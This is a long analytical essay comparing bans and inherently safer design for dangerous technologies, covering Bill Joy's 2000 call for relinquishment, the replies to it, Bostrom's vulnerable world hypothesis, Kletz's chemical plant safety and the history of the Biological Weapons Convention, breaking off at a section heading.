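# Banning Dangerous Technologies or Designing Them Safely: Relinquishment, Enforcement and AI

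## Stopping a technology or building it safely: what each needs to work

Some technologies could cause irreparable harm. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens are familiar examples, and scientists have since added to the list self-copying machines too small to see, bacteria built from mirror-image molecules, and artificial intelligence more capable than its makers. One broad response is not to build the technology or, more strictly, not to pursue the research that leads to it. The other is to build it in a form that cannot do the harm. Arms negotiators, molecular biologists and chemical manufacturers faced this choice before AI companies did, and they did not all choose the same response.

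A ban fails when somebody breaks it and the others cannot detect the violation or do anything about it, while even a good safe design does not stop somebody from building the dangerous version to save money or do damage. Which problem matters more depends on the technology and how many people can build it.

### Positions from a permanent ban to a safe design

Relinquishment means deciding not to develop a technology, or not to pursue the knowledge it needs, because of its dangers. The computer scientist Bill Joy popularized the term in *Why the future doesn’t need us* (2000), which warned about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. A permanent ban makes that decision a rule for everyone, with no end date. A moratorium is a halt that is meant to end after a stated time or when a stated condition is met.

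Relinquishment can also be fine-grained, which means giving up only specified dangerous designs or experiments while the rest of the field continues. In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) accepted that some things should stay unbuilt and argued that the real disagreement was about "granularity". He rejected giving up nanotechnology as a field but supported a guideline under which nanotechnologists would forgo machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment.

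Safe design means building a technology so that the hazard is absent or cannot spread, instead of relying on users to behave well. It can be combined with prohibition more easily than the dispute between their supporters suggests, because a law can ban every version of a technology except a safe one. Kurzweil also mentioned such a rule, which would ban self-copying machines that carry their own copying instructions but allow machines that have to fetch them from a secure central server. The rule would still need enforcement, but people would be less tempted to break it because they could get most of what they wanted legally.

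### What a ban needs

Anyone who wants to ban a technology has to define what the ban covers, which is hard when the same knowledge or equipment has both harmless and harmful uses, a property called dual use. Kurzweil's example was biotechnology, which by 2000 had already given patients human insulin and better AIDS treatments. He expected that a routine laboratory in the same field would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. Banning only the pathogen would avoid giving up the field's medical benefits, but inspectors would then have to tell forbidden projects from permitted ones that use the same equipment.

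Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Enforceability is broader, and depends on whether the parties can detect breaches and respond to them well enough that nearly everyone able to break the rule complies. An agreement can be verifiable without being enforceable if, for example, inspectors can find a secret plant but no government is willing to act on the finding. Both verification and enforcement are easier where there is a chokepoint, a scarce input that governments can use to control the technology. Enriched uranium and advanced chips are two examples. Some proposals for AI set a limit on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

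Bans have poor prospects where no chokepoint exists. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. He thought a fully watertight ban would be exceedingly difficult, at least in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, and for technologies that need neither rare materials nor large factories. He still saw a use for bans that can't be perfectly enforced. Such a ban may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, because a little smuggling does only a little damage, but a single breach could be terminal if the technology is a machine that copies itself in the wild.

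In that second kind of case, states that never signed the treaty matter as much as those that signed and cheat. Bostrom pointed out that bargaining by holdouts might make it infeasible to buy them all in, even if everybody would gain from a universal treaty. If persuasion and pressure failed, he argued, the coalition would have to use or threaten force, up to a preemptive strike on a sovereign country. He confined this to an extreme case in which failure to act would very probably mean catastrophe. Even so, the argument suggests how far states might have to go to enforce a ban that must never fail, and a coalition that misjudged the danger would have started a war for nothing. Anyone unwilling to go that far has a reason to look hard for a safer design.

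### What a safe design needs

The most developed account of safe design comes from chemical engineering. In 1977 Trevor Kletz, of the British company ICI, gave a lecture titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". Designers had usually identified a plant's hazards and then added protective equipment to control them. Kletz wanted them to ask first whether each hazard was necessary, because removing one would also remove the need for equipment to control it.

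Kletz's later review, *Inherently Safer Plants*, lists the ways to do this. A designer can use less of the dangerous material, replace it with a safer one, use it in a less hazardous form, or remove the dangerous equipment or operation. Two earlier disasters supported his case. At Flixborough in England in 1974, cyclohexane leaked from an oxidation plant and the vapour cloud exploded. The plant held a great deal of hot liquid under pressure because each pass converted only a small part of the raw material, so most of it had to go round many times. A more efficient reaction would have needed a smaller stock. At Bhopal in India ten years later, the chemical intermediate methyl isocyanate leaked. Storing such intermediates was convenient but not essential, and many companies cut their stocks drastically after the accident.

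By Kletz's strict standard, inherent safety means removing the hazard. A water spray is active protection against fire, since a person or a device has to turn it on, and the valves may stick. Fire insulation is passive protection and works without anyone's help, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. Only a non-flammable material removes the possibility of fire. Similarly, using carbon dioxide instead of sulphuric acid to adjust the pH of drinking water prevents overdosing, because excess carbon dioxide does not dissolve. Containment, which uses physical or biological barriers to keep a hazardous thing where people are working on it, is usually protection rather than inherent safety, because the hazard remains behind the barrier.

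Inherently safer design has limits. Petrol is useful because it burns, and no refinery design will change that. Kletz warned that inherently safer designs do not guarantee complete safety, and when he published his lecture in 1978 he said he was not proposing to ban plants with large stocks, only that designers should aim for small ones. Still, his slogan taken to its limit is an argument for relinquishment, because a technology that nobody has cannot leak. Supporters of relinquishment and supporters of safer design disagree about how much has to be removed to eliminate a hazard, which is sometimes the whole technology.

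Good designs also spread slowly. Kletz described Higee, a compact rotating device for distillation that could halve the capital cost of the equipment and reduce the stock of dangerous liquid. Very few were in use, even at the company that invented it. Operating managers doubted that rotating machinery would be reliable, and project managers would not risk a delay for a saving that was small compared with the cost of the whole plant. Large firms with strong reasons to avoid explosions were slow to adopt a design that was both safer and cheaper, so a safer design that puts its users at some disadvantage will probably spread even more slowly.

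All of this concerns accidents, which the people involved want to avoid. A safe design can also make deliberate misuse somewhat harder, since a chemical plant that stores less poison gives a thief less to steal. But it reduces the danger only from builders who adopt it, and a group that wants a poison or a plague will choose a design that produces it. Non-adopters are builders who ignore a ban or a safe design that others have accepted. They may be careless or hostile, and better engineering by other builders doesn't stop them in either case.

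### Three illustrations in numbers

Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the number of builders and on the few who don't take part. The figures are illustrations, not estimates for a real technology.

Suppose that a ban binds *n* actors, and that each has the same independent chance *p* of breaking it in any year. The probability that the ban survives *T* years is (1 − *p*)^(*nT*). If *p* is 1% and *T* is ten years, a ban on five actors has about a 61% chance of holding, and a ban on a hundred has about a 0.004% chance. For the ban on a hundred actors to have a 90% chance of lasting ten years, each actor's yearly chance of breaking it would have to fall to about one in 9,500. Shorter bans are also more likely to hold. With twenty actors and a *p* of 1%, a ban has a 13% chance of lasting ten years but a 55% chance of lasting three, so a short moratorium with a definite purpose is much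 less demanding than a permanent ban.

In the second illustration, cheating on a ban is worthwhile when the gain exceeds the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty. If the gain is 10 units and the penalty is 40, deterrence requires a detection probability above 25%. If a permitted safe design already supplies 7 of those 10 units, cheating gains only the remaining 3, and a detection probability above 7.5% is enough. A good substitute can therefore reduce the amount of inspection a ban needs. But when the gain is larger than the penalty, as it might be for a government that expected the forbidden technology to decide a war, even certain detection would not deter cheating.

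To illustrate the third, suppose twenty builders each run a 1% risk of an accident every year, which makes 0.20 expected accidents a year. A new design cuts the risk tenfold, and eighteen builders adopt it. The expected number falls to 0.038, of which the eighteen contribute 0.018 and the two non-adopters contribute 0.020, more than half. Making the design perfect for the eighteen would bring the total down to 0.020, and so would persuading the last two to adopt it as it is. The calculation covers only accidents, so it does not apply if one of the two is trying to cause a disaster.

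In practice, actors influence one another. A government that suspects its rival of cheating may cheat first, while shared norms discourage cheating. If the hundred actors in the first illustration always acted together, the same 1% annual risk would give their ban a 90% chance of lasting the decade, but if it broke, all hundred would break it at once. The numbers also change over time. As a technology gets cheaper, new actors gain access to it every year, and builders who accept a slower, safer design may lose customers to those who don't, which increases the dangerous share of the industry. The arithmetic also treats all breaches and accidents as equally severe, although the first may be tolerable with some technologies and impossible to recover from with others.

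### When to act, and in what order

Both responses face a problem of timing that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980 in *The Social Control of Technology*. People can avoid a technology's harms only if they know about them while they can still change the technology. Early on, change is easy, but nobody knows enough about the harms to justify it. By the time the harms are plain, control "has become costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's main example, the motor car. Its design and use could still have been changed easily in 1908, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol.

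Collingridge had given up on predicting a technology's effects, so he advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that scholars constantly cite the dilemma but neglect his remedies, such as keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. Croy fairly objects that flexibility costs money, and that in the early days, when it would help most, nobody can say how much is worth paying for, because that requires the forecasts Collingridge ruled out. Croy would settle for having some correctable options among those under development.

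Regulation has worked better than the strictest form of the dilemma implies. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, describes decades of success in limiting pollution and industrial danger, mostly where a new technology did damage in a familiar way, through known materials and energy flows. Regulators usually lagged behind and then caught up. The article finds the record worse for newly discovered mechanisms of harm and for broad, loosely defined capabilities. In a 2001 collection of case histories, the European Environment Agency found that adequate information about a hazard had often existed well before regulators took decisive action, but that it either failed to reach the right people in time or was not believed.

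Catching up works only if the early damage is survivable, as the UCLA article concedes. If a technology's first serious accident could make recovery impossible, people have to decide what to do before the danger is proven. Advocates of a ban then have the difficult task of asking people to give up visible benefits to prevent a harm nobody has seen. Designers are in no better position, because they have to remove a hazard they have never observed.

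If the Technological Completion Conjecture is right, a ban on one line of research can only delay a capability. Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) proposed this conjecture, which holds that unless research and development effectively stop, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. The reasoning is that even if one route is neglected, instruments and general understanding improve until following it takes very little effort, or until somebody reaches the same capability another way.

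Bostrom described how the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too hard ever to reach, or people might never develop the one technology that leads to it. He added that having a capability does not mean using it in a particular way, or at all. A ban on use could therefore last even if the conjecture is true.

His own policy follows from the belief that people have more control over the order in which technologies are invented than over which ones are eventually invented. Differential technological development, as Bostrom defined it in the earlier paper, means trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biology, that would mean developing vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors before new biological agents. In nanotechnology, it would mean having defences in place before many independent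 powers had the means of attack. The policy needs only a delay long enough for the protection to arrive, not a complete ban. In the first illustration, that is a smaller *T*. It is hard to know which technologies protect. In 2002 Bostrom put superintelligence, AI substantially better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, among those worth having early, since it could help with other dangers and people would eventually have to face its own dangers anyway. Many who now want to halt superintelligence accept the principle of ordering technologies this way but would put superintelligence last.

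### Five questions for each case

Actual bans and actual designs differ on all these points at once, and a bare count of successes and failures would hide the reasons. Five questions make the cases comparable:

1. What was restricted: a whole field, a product, or only certain designs and experiments?
2. What safer design existed at the time, and how much of the benefit did it keep?
3. Who could break the rule, and did they need anything scarce to do it?
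4. How would a breach show, and would it show before the damage was done?
5. What happened?

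## Bill Joy's call for relinquishment in 2000 and the replies

When Bill Joy published his essay in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, he was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, the computer company he had co-founded. He had also worked on the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and on the Java programming language, so critics could hardly dismiss him as an enemy of technology. Joy traced his alarm to a 1998 conversation in a hotel bar, where Ray Kurzweil predicted that people would become robots or merge with them. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book that presented this future as a utopia, and Joy was sure it understated the dangers. Kurzweil became his best-known critic, although they agreed about most of what would be technically possible.

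### The argument

Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. He wrote that a bomb explodes only once, while an engineered organism, a molecular machine or a robot might copy itself, so a single accident or attack could keep growing. The nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century had required rare materials, protected information or large-scale activity. Joy expected the new technologies to require only knowledge, which would allow small groups and individuals to cause mass destruction.

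Joy argued that commerce added to the danger. Governments had developed the older weapons in their own laboratories, whereas companies were developing the new technologies for profit and under pressure from competitors. Small advances, each sensible on its own, would together amount to great power. Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". Both estimates were personal judgements, but they showed that others also took extinction seriously.

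Joy then ruled out the alternatives. He argued that leaving Earth would abandon most of its people, and that the emigrants might take their problems with them. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had proposed an immune system for the biosphere, made of molecular machines that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy objected that it could malfunction, as immune systems do, and attack the biosphere itself. He thought that shields against engineered organisms and robots would also come too late and be at least as dangerous to develop as the threats themselves. He concluded that the only realistic course was relinquishment, "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

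The weakest step in Joy's argument is his rejection of shields. He defended it in some detail for nanotechnology, then extended it to genetic engineering and robotics in a couple of sentences. Vaccines shield people against disease without threatening the biosphere. Joy could have made the more plausible claim that defences would be insufficient on their own. But defences might then work in combination with limited restrictions, and relinquishment would no longer be the only option.

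### How Joy expected to enforce it

Joy considered verification difficult but possible. He wrote that it becomes harder in direct proportion to the difficulty of telling forbidden work from legitimate work. Nuclear energy was easier to verify because its commercial and military uses were reasonably separable and instruments could detect the radioactivity. The new technologies are dual use, and their commercial and military uses are not separable in this way.

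Joy therefore expected a system like the one for biological weapons but on an unprecedented scale, covering computer networks as well as physical sites. He admitted that people would strongly resist the loss of privacy and freedom. Companies would have to show inspectors their trade secrets, and he hoped new legal protections would make this acceptable, though he did not describe any. The biological weapons system was also a poor model, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection body.

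Joy relied on scientists for the rest, asking them to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even at great personal sacrifice. Whistleblowing works better against large projects than small ones. If each insider independently has a 5% chance of reporting, a secret programme with a hundred staff has a 99% chance of exposure, while a cell of three has a 14% chance. A lone builder has no colleagues to report him. Whistleblowing is therefore least useful against individuals and small groups, which Joy feared most. He also didn't say who would punish violations or what should happen to a country that refused to take part.

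### Kurzweil and the underground argument

Kurzweil often defended Joy's account of the dangers against sceptics, but he opposed a broad ban, partly on practical grounds. Nanotechnology resulted from a trend toward miniaturization in all technology, and many separate projects were pursuing it for different purposes. *The Ethics of Nanotechnology* (Khushf, 2004) gives this argument some support. Researchers were using the name for work on catalysts, electronics and drugs, while only one company said it aimed to build assemblers, hypothetical machines that would build products atom by atom. A ban on everything called nanotechnology would therefore have stopped a good deal of ordinary chemistry as well as that company's work.

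Joy may not have wanted such a ban. He wrote of giving up "certain" technologies, and he thought that rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably good. But he never listed what would be forbidden, and many readers took him to mean whole fields. Kurzweil had the stronger argument here, because nobody can inspect for violations of a rule that doesn't specify what it prohibits.

Kurzweil also argued that broad bans would push the work underground, where it would continue "unimpeded by ethics or regulation" and leave terrorists with a monopoly on the expertise. This is a serious objection, and Joy's own premises strengthen it. He wrote that ideas, unlike uranium, need no mining or refining and can be copied freely. If knowledge is all that anyone needs, a group loses very little by working in secret. Joy did not explain how a ban would address this.

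The argument is strong against a ban on something whose recipe is already public, but much weaker when the technology still needs decades of research by a whole industry. Kurzweil held that competition drives these technologies forward and that abandoning them would be "economic suicide". A broad ban would cut off the industry's money, along with the journals, suppliers and trained staff that a hidden group also needs. Underground work would continue, but far more slowly than open research would have.

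Kurzweil's alternative combined narrow prohibitions with regulation, police surveillance and defences specific to each technology. He cited computer viruses as evidence that such defences can work. People had feared that self-copying programs would destroy computer networks, yet he put the damage at much less than a tenth of 1% of the benefit from computers and communication links. Joy, who had spent 25 years working on computer networking, had already argued in his original essay that a computer virus at worst disables a machine or takes down a network, whereas a replicator in the physical world could do irreversible damage. Kurzweil conceded the difference but expected a lethal threat to provoke a much more intense response. Even a more intense response may not be enough, however. Network defenders could learn from their failures because the owner of an infected computer can wipe it and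 start again, which may not be possible after a physical replicator spreads.

### More on disarming the responsible

The harshest reply came from the philosopher Max More. In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling". He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because disbelief risks an infinite loss. A simple inequality shows what is at issue. Giving up a technology is worthwhile if

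(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *B*,

where *p*₀ is the probability of catastrophe without the ban, *p*₁ is the probability with it, *L* is the loss from a catastrophe, and *B* is the benefit given up plus the cost of enforcement. With a large enough *L*, almost any reduction in risk seems to justify any sacrifice. More disputed every term.

Max More thought a ban would make *p*₁ higher than *p*₀, in which case no value of *L* could justify it. He argued that six billion people would never all agree to give up technologies with such medical, material and military value. The world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, although they are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. A partial agreement would be worse than none, because it would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He saw some use for voluntary limits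 on dangerous designs, but expected careless and hostile people to ignore those as well. He wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster and concentrate on defences.

The unilateral disarmament argument also assumes that having the technology helps a country defend itself, and that the holdouts could develop it without the leaders' research. Neither is true of every technology. A country that gives up vaccine research loses protection, but one that stops making plagues does not, because a stockpiled plague can't treat anyone. Joy had partly anticipated the disarmament objection when he praised the United States for abandoning biological weapons without preconditions. He said the weapons would have taken enormous effort to create, but rogue states and terrorists could then have copied them easily, so the country was safer without them. More did not discuss this example. His argument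 is stronger where the same research leads to both the weapon and the defence, because Joy had dismissed defences and had nothing to offer a country that needed one.

More's estimate of *B* was also much higher than Joy's. Billions of people were ill or hungry, implants were already restoring hearing and sight, and he hoped that biotechnology and nanotechnology would eventually conquer ageing. He thought that forgoing these benefits meant choosing continued suffering. Joy had acknowledged the "untold promise" of the three technologies, but he never weighed it against the risk. A partial answer to More is that a temporary halt only delays the benefits, while extinction would end them for good. However, people who died during the delay would still miss those benefits.

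Finally, More wrote that even if relinquishment improved humanity's chances of survival, it might not be the most ethical choice for people who value knowledge and intellectual progress. But only living people can enjoy those goods, so they are also reasons to avoid extinction. More was also mistaken in complaining that Joy had ignored Kurzweil's prediction that people and machines would gradually merge. Joy had discussed the prediction and rejected it because he doubted that a person downloaded into a machine would still be human.

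### Dertouzos on acting without foresight

Michael Dertouzos of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science rejected any attempt to judge technologies in advance. In his MIT Technology Review column *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), he recalled that engineers had built time-shared computers in 1963 to spread the cost of a $2 million processor, and that the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, began as a way to avoid buying more machines. Both succeeded instead because they let people share information. He added that people cannot agree even in hindsight whether cars have been good for society, and Joy was asking them to judge technologies that did not yet exist.

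Joy also believed that technology has unpredictable effects, citing antibiotic resistance as an example, but he drew the opposite conclusion. Unpredictability is a reason to distrust both forecasts of disaster and assurances of safety, so it cannot settle on its own whether to go ahead. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, an exchange of letters that the magazine printed afterwards, Kurzweil called the point irrelevant. He wrote that people can see the danger in every college laboratory being able to make self-replicating pathogens without foreseeing every use of biotechnology.

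Dertouzos did want people to remain "ready to stop, when danger is imminent", but that requires some of the foresight he said they lacked. Joy had argued against waiting that long because the final step to a self-copying machine or organism, unlike the building of the first atomic bomb, might be small and sudden. People who did the right thing only at the last moment might be too late.

In the same exchange, Dertouzos wrote that good and evil are in people rather than in their tools, so the ratio of good to evil uses stays about the same through the ages. Even if this is true, the number of dangerous people with access to a technology can change enormously. Suppose one person in ten million would commit mass murder given the means. At that rate, the expected number of such murderers is 0.0001 among a thousand people able to build the weapon, and ten among a hundred million.

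### Brown and Duguid on society's brakes

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, thought Joy had overlooked the forces that slow technologies down. Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, recalled that futurists in the 1950s had predicted a nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties got in the way. Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, added that in 1974 experts were still forecasting some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, and that the country had about 100. Genetically modified crops had recently met similar resistance. The company that licensed StarLink, a modified corn, had earned less than $1 million from it and was spending hundreds of millions to deal with contaminated crops.

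These are good examples of how societies restrain companies, which need customers, permits and investors. Someone building a weapon in secret needs none of these, so the pressures Brown and Duguid described might work on careless firms but would do little about the malicious individuals Joy feared. The same pressures that slowed nuclear power did not prevent the nuclear arms race, and India and Pakistan had just joined the nuclear powers when Joy wrote.

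Brown and Duguid also understated how much Joy had considered society. They described his solution as principled individuals refusing to work on dangerous technologies, but he had also called for a collective decision about what to relinquish and for inspection to enforce it, and both would depend on institutions. Brown and Duguid wanted new institutions too, modeled on the many that Americans had founded in the early twentieth century and at the start of the atomic age, but they did not say what the new ones would do.

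Brown and Duguid also questioned the basis of Joy's case, self-replication, by pointing out that nothing copies itself in isolation. A replicator needs a suitable environment, and the first artificial ones would be weak and would depend on laboratory conditions that people control. Even a natural virus will kill its hosts and die out with them if it is too efficient. This argument is persuasive for molecular machines and robots, which would have to start from nothing, but less so for pathogens, which already thrive in the wild. An engineer could also get around the limit on efficiency with a virus that spreads for a long time before it kills. In 2002, Bostrom listed such a virus among the possible causes of human extinction.

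### From relinquishment to worldwide policing

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom also introduced a general term for the kind of disaster Joy had in mind. He defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or to reduce its potential drastically and permanently. He ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as the most likely cause of a sudden extinction and placed nanotechnology accidents well below it, because careful engineers have many ways to prevent accidents. This ranking is a problem for advocates of safe design, whose methods work best against accidents.

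Bostrom partly agreed with Joy about shields. A destructive molecular machine seemed to him considerably easier to develop than a defence against it, so he expected a period in which the technology would have to be kept out of the wrong hands. A similar danger had already appeared in biology, where Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. They soon published the results in the open scientific literature.

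In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked what it would take to survive a technology of this kind. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back. He imagined an alternative history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass.

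In this history the physicist Leo Szilard discovers the method in 1933 and wants to keep it secret. If he asks his colleagues to stop publishing without saying why, few will listen, but if he explains, he spreads the discovery. If he persuades the American government to ban nuclear physics, university departments close, and their former students speculate about the reason until some work it out. Others publish the secret in protest, spies carry it abroad, and foreign scientists discover it for themselves. A ban on glass might follow, but only after bombs had destroyed several cities, and enforcing it would take police raids and networks of informers.

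The example exposes a problem in Joy's plan. He wanted transparency so that inspectors could tell forbidden research from permitted research. But when an idea itself is dangerous, a precise list of forbidden research shows people where to look, and a vague list is hard to enforce. Real nuclear weapons, however, need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which inspectors can look for without teaching anybody to build a bomb.

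Bostrom hypothesized that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what he called the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no dependable way to solve its most serious coordination problems. People also have very diverse motives, and a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. He defined devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

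Bostrom named four ways to make such a world stable: restricting technological development, ensuring that the world no longer contains a large population with the usual range of human motives, establishing extremely effective preventive policing, and establishing effective global governance. The Next Web (2019) reproduced the list and called it terrifying. Joy had concentrated on restricting development. For a technology as simple as the imaginary bomb, though, a restriction would not last without policing and agreement between states. General protection would require real-time surveillance of the entire world, in some scenarios before anyone had made the invention. Bostrom called it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The forum post *The vulnerable world hypothesis by Bostrom* quotes his conclusion that these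 considerations give a "pro tanto" reason (one that other reasons may outweigh) to strengthen surveillance and preventive policing.

### Objections to the price

The economist Robin Hanson replied to the idea before it reached a journal. According to a published summary, Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable to cheap mass destruction and warned about relying too heavily on governance. The harm from a surveillance state is certain and immediate, but nobody knows whether the urn contains a black ball.

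Worldwide policing is also dangerous in itself. Whoever controlled it could use it against political opponents, who would have nowhere to go under a single world system. Such a tyranny might never end, in which case it could count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's own definition. Surveillance may also antagonize people, including some of those it is meant to stop. A system that caught most offenders but not all would take away everybody's privacy without removing the danger, since a single missed offender could cause a catastrophe.

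Brown and Duguid had warned earlier that exaggerated threats lead to harmful responses, citing the economist Thomas Malthus. He calculated that by 2000 the population would have grown 256-fold and food production only nine-fold. Instead, the population grew about six-fold, and food production kept pace. But his reasoning had helped to justify the harsh Poor Laws of nineteenth-century Britain. Brown and Duguid feared that overestimates of technological danger might similarly make civil liberties look like "an expendable luxury".

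Bostrom could reply that his claim is conditional. He wrote that even people who distrust government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. He also described narrower measures against particular dangers, such as having a few closely monitored companies sell synthetic DNA as a service so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine. Such measures restrict liberty much less, and they are possible wherever a technology depends on something scarce. The case for a large increase in surveillance applies only to a technology that anyone can build from common materials, and none of the objectors has shown how else to survive such a technology.

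### The forecasts and what happened

Governments did not take Joy's advice. The environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama joined him in calling for a moratorium, as Khushf reports, but the United States government spent $774 million on nanotechnology in 2003 and planned to spend more the next year. Joy and Kurzweil both gave dates for their predictions, and many of those dates have passed.

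| Forecast | Forecaster | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Electronics made from single molecules mature and become enormously lucrative by 2010 | Joy | Did not happen; chipmakers kept improving silicon |
| The enabling breakthrough for assemblers is quite likely by 2020 | Joy | No assembler exists |
| Self-copying molecular machines are at least one decade away, and probably more than two | Kurzweil | None exists |
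| Self-copying molecular machines are feasible in the 2020s, if not sooner | Kurzweil, in Kurzweil and Dertouzos | None so far, with three years left |
| Computing power makes an intelligent robot possible by 2030 | Joy | Still open |

In Partisan Review (2002), Kurzweil recalled a Nobel Prize-winning biologist who had said that runaway nanotechnology would not appear for a hundred years. Kurzweil thought this a fair estimate at the current rate of progress, but he believed that the rate was doubling every decade. If it doubles smoothly, a hundred years of progress takes about thirty, which would bring the danger to around 2032. There is little sign of such nanotechnology so far. The chemist Richard Smalley had argued that Drexler misunderstood basic chemistry, and in 2004 Khushf described assemblers as far outside mainstream research. A ban on nanotechnology in 2000 would have considerably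 hindered ordinary research, while inspectors spent a quarter of a century looking for a machine that nobody was close to building.

The biological forecasts are harder to check. No engineered plague on the scale Joy feared is known to have occurred, but a laboratory able to make one might show no outward sign of it.

The sceptics did worse on artificial intelligence. Brown and Duguid wrote in 2000 that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's language skills and common sense. Dertouzos saw no technologies on the research horizon that would make computers intelligent. Programs now learn from enormous amounts of text, hold open-ended conversations and write software, though machines have been slower to acquire a five-year-old's physical skills. Dertouzos had advised waiting until more than imagination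 supported the danger. Waiting has so far done no harm in nanotechnology, but in AI it gave companies two decades to build a large industry that anyone seeking a ban would now have to confront.

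## Biological weapons: a ban without inspection

The United States had done roughly what Bill Joy asked when it renounced biological weapons, a decision he called a "shining example of relinquishment". It helped to produce the first treaty banning a whole class of weapons of mass destruction. No one has shown that the United States broke its word, but the Soviet Union signed the same treaty and then built the largest known biological weapons programme of any country.

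### Why Nixon gave the weapons up

By 1969 the United States had been developing biological weapons for about 25 years. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* recounts that the country was under pressure at home and abroad over its use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird recommended an immediate review, according to documents in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*.

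Officials doubted that biological weapons were much use to a nuclear power. The weapons take days to disable anyone, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own side. A nuclear power can also deter a biological attack without having its own biological weapons. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled the president saying that he would answer germs with nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep some capacity but were overruled.

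Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued, much as Joy did later, that the programme endangered the country by developing a cheap weapon that poorer enemies could copy. The Soviet Union did copy some of the American work. In slides published by CISSM (2013), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas report that Soviet designers adapted one of their bombs almost directly from an American model.

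In public, Nixon gave a simpler reason. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), in the Public Papers of the Presidents, he warned of "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", including global epidemics. The United States would renounce all methods of biological warfare, dispose of its stocks and confine its research to defence, such as immunization. Nixon's advisers thought the country could do without biological weapons. In the same statement, he renounced only the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemical weapons, so the country could still keep its nerve gas for retaliation.

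The example is weaker than Joy suggested because the nuclear arsenal could do most of what biological weapons could, and Joy had no comparable substitute for the technologies he wanted to give up. Nixon also gave up weapons rather than knowledge, since defensive research on the same diseases continued.

### A treaty that judges purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. They also give up weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents, and may not help anyone else acquire them. Members had to destroy existing stocks or divert them to peaceful use within nine months.

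The drafters defined the offence by purpose because the materials are dual use. A ban on a dangerous microbe would also stop work on a vaccine against it. A fixed list of banned agents would go out of date as biologists learned to make new organisms, whereas a rule about purpose covers agents nobody had thought of in 1972. The disadvantage is that an inspector can see a culture or a production line but not what its owner intends. Quantity gives a little evidence of intent, since few peaceful projects need tonnes of a pathogen.

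The Convention has no inspectors to make these judgements. According to CISSM, Britain's original draft included verification and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both. The Soviet Union had long refused to let foreign inspectors roam its territory. The United States doubted that inspection could work in biology, and it could tolerate some risk of cheating because it had decided that the weapons were of little value. Nixon had said that American intelligence agencies would keep watching other countries.

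A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation, even of itself. No government used the complaint procedure until 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running military biological laboratories. The Council rejected Russia's proposal for an investigation, with only Russia and China voting in favour.

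### Biopreparat

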